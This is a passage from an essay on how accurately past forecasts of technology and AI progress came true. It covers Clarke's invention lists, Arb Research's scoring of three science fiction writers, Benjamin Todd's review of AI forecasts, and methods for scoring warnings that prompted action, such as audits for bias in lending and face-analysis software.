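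The two shares calculated from these lists mean very little, because Clarke picked the entries himself and admitted that the second list was deliberately provocative. Seven of the 16 expected entries, or 44 percent, exist (cars, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships, telephones and the transmutation of elements). Together with the 16 unexpected ones, 23 things on the lists exist, and people had expected 30 percent of them.

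Clarke also seems to have sorted the inventions without searching old documents. Kelly writes in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* that he knows of no data behind the lists, and that Clarke asked whether someone like Benjamin Franklin or Leonardo da Vinci would be baffled by the device. That is different from asking whether anyone had predicted it. Clarke mentions that the physicist Ernest Rutherford often made fun of people who predicted that we would one day harness the energy in matter. Since some people expected nuclear energy, it belongs on the expected list, at least by the test Clarke says he applied.

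An expected invention can also raise questions that nobody asked in advance. The car is on Clarke's expected list, yet nobody asked who should have the use of city streets until cars were already on them. According to Kelly, Clarke thought it was easy to imagine the car but hard to foresee what would follow if everybody had one, such as vast parking lots. A better version of his lists would therefore include each question, with the date of the earliest document that states it.

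### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The most careful scoring of individuals' old predictions comes from Arb Research, a small research firm. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked it to score the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who were famous for something other than being right.

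In about eight weeks, Arb's researchers collected roughly a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and extracted every prediction about technology they could find. Contractors helped mark each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rate how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. The firm offered readers five dollars for each cell of the data they got it to correct. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding the ambiguous ones, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent.

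Karnofsky also gives separate figures for predictions about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

| Writer | Right about what technology could do | Right about its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
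| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did worse on effects than on the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found the same pattern in American predictions from that period, with significantly lower accuracy for effects. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and technical expertise helped little, if at all. This is a problem for anyone listing questions, because people usually have to decide what to do about a technology's effects.

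Karnofsky concludes that the record is "fine" but concedes that there is no clear standard for a good score. His disagreements with Arb's contractors show how much the scores depend on judgement. The contractors lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's 1964 forecast that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on earth without knowing the friends' location, but Karnofsky still thinks it impressive. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

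Arb's data record only Asimov's wrong answers, not the developments he never mentioned. They also cover a third of his nonfiction, so a topic missing there might appear in the rest. The firm left out fiction, which was right for scoring forecasts but would be a mistake in a search for early questions. Wells, for example, used a novel to raise the question of who could safely own atomic bombs.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

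In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd similarly compared 18 months of AI progress with the expectations of superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

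Todd made formal forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. He thinks one mistake was to treat the scores as points on an ordinary scale, when progress was steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as a rise from 10 to 20.

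He counts three of his formal forecasts as within the range he gave and two as much too slow. The panel's organisers had set those questions in advance, so he had little room to favour himself. The numbers in an article he published in March 2025 were less formal, and he can say only that about three were on track and "three or four" were too slow. He seems to be honest, but the second count is inexact because he scored himself without fixed criteria.

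Todd's exercise also records wrong answers. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. An error that large has much the same effect as leaving the question out, because a mathematical society that trusted the median would have seen no hurry to decide how to check such proofs or who should get credit for them.

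The scoring leaves out questions that arose in the same months but that the panel didn't ask. For example, no forecaster lost points over the American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, because the panel had not asked about orders of that kind. To measure how often this happened, somebody would have to list the important decisions about AI since 2025 without looking at the panel's questions, and then count how many the questions missed.

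### Warnings that people heed

A good warning can make itself look false. If people act on it and the harm does not come, a scorer who looks only at outcomes will count it as a false alarm. The trouble is confined to one of four cases:

| | Harm came | Harm did not come |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acted | The warning was right | The warning was a false alarm |
| People acted | The action was too late or too weak | Either the action worked or there was little danger |

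Lazar believes discriminatory machine learning belongs in the last case. Software trained on past decisions about loans or jobs can learn to disadvantage minorities. He observes that the harm has been less severe than someone who knew the research might have feared. He credits the researchers, who demonstrated the bias early, proposed remedies, and argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

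He may be right, but he gives no measurements, and there are at least three other explanations. The danger may have been smaller than the researchers thought, or organisations may have adopted the software more slowly than expected. The harm may also have happened without anyone measuring it, since people who are refused a loan seldom learn how the lender decided.

The best evidence would come from comparing organisations that received a warning with similar ones that did not. One good example concerns programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, not decisions about loans. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three companies' programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women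 had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31 and 23 percent of these women. This is strong evidence that a public warning changed the products, but it does not show how many people would have suffered if the products hadn't changed.

For lending, a researcher could compare changes over time. Suppose that some lenders changed their software after the warnings, and that the gap in refusals between equally creditworthy Black and white applicants fell there from 10 percentage points to 4. At lenders that did nothing, it fell from 10 to 8. The warnings would then account for

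(10 − 4) − (10 − 8) = 4 points

of the improvement. Even this may be too low, because lenders that ignored the warnings could have bought software that the supplier had already repaired. The same problem affects arguments about the year 2000 computer bug. Countries that spent little on it had few serious failures, which makes the danger look exaggerated, but many of them were using programs that American companies had fixed.

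Researchers could also run the abandoned versions of the software on real applicants' records and count how many people the software would have wrongly refused. This is the most direct test of Lazar's claim, provided companies have kept the old versions and will share them. If the old software treats the groups alike, the warnings prevented little.

The results of relaxing a precaution are also informative. The American government adopted strict rules on splicing DNA after the Asilomar meeting and began to loosen them within a few years. Laboratories then did far more of this work without the outbreak some biologists had feared. This suggests the danger was smaller than those biologists thought, though what biologists learned under the strict rules may have made the later work safer.

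A warning is much easier to score if its author states what will happen if nobody acts and what will happen if people do, with a probability for each. A forecaster might give a 60 percent chance that lenders who do not test their software will discriminate, and a 15 percent chance that lenders who test it will. Scorers can then check the first figure against lenders who did not test and the second against those who did.

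The first figure needs careful wording because lenders who see no danger are the least likely to test. A forecaster asked about "lenders who do not test" may reasonably pick a low number, since many of them will have had little to worry about. The author should ask what would happen if lenders chosen at random did not test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a similar flaw in ordinary conditional forecasts, which show what tends to accompany an event and not what the event causes. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. For now, authors should get both probabilities from human forecasters as well as AI ones.
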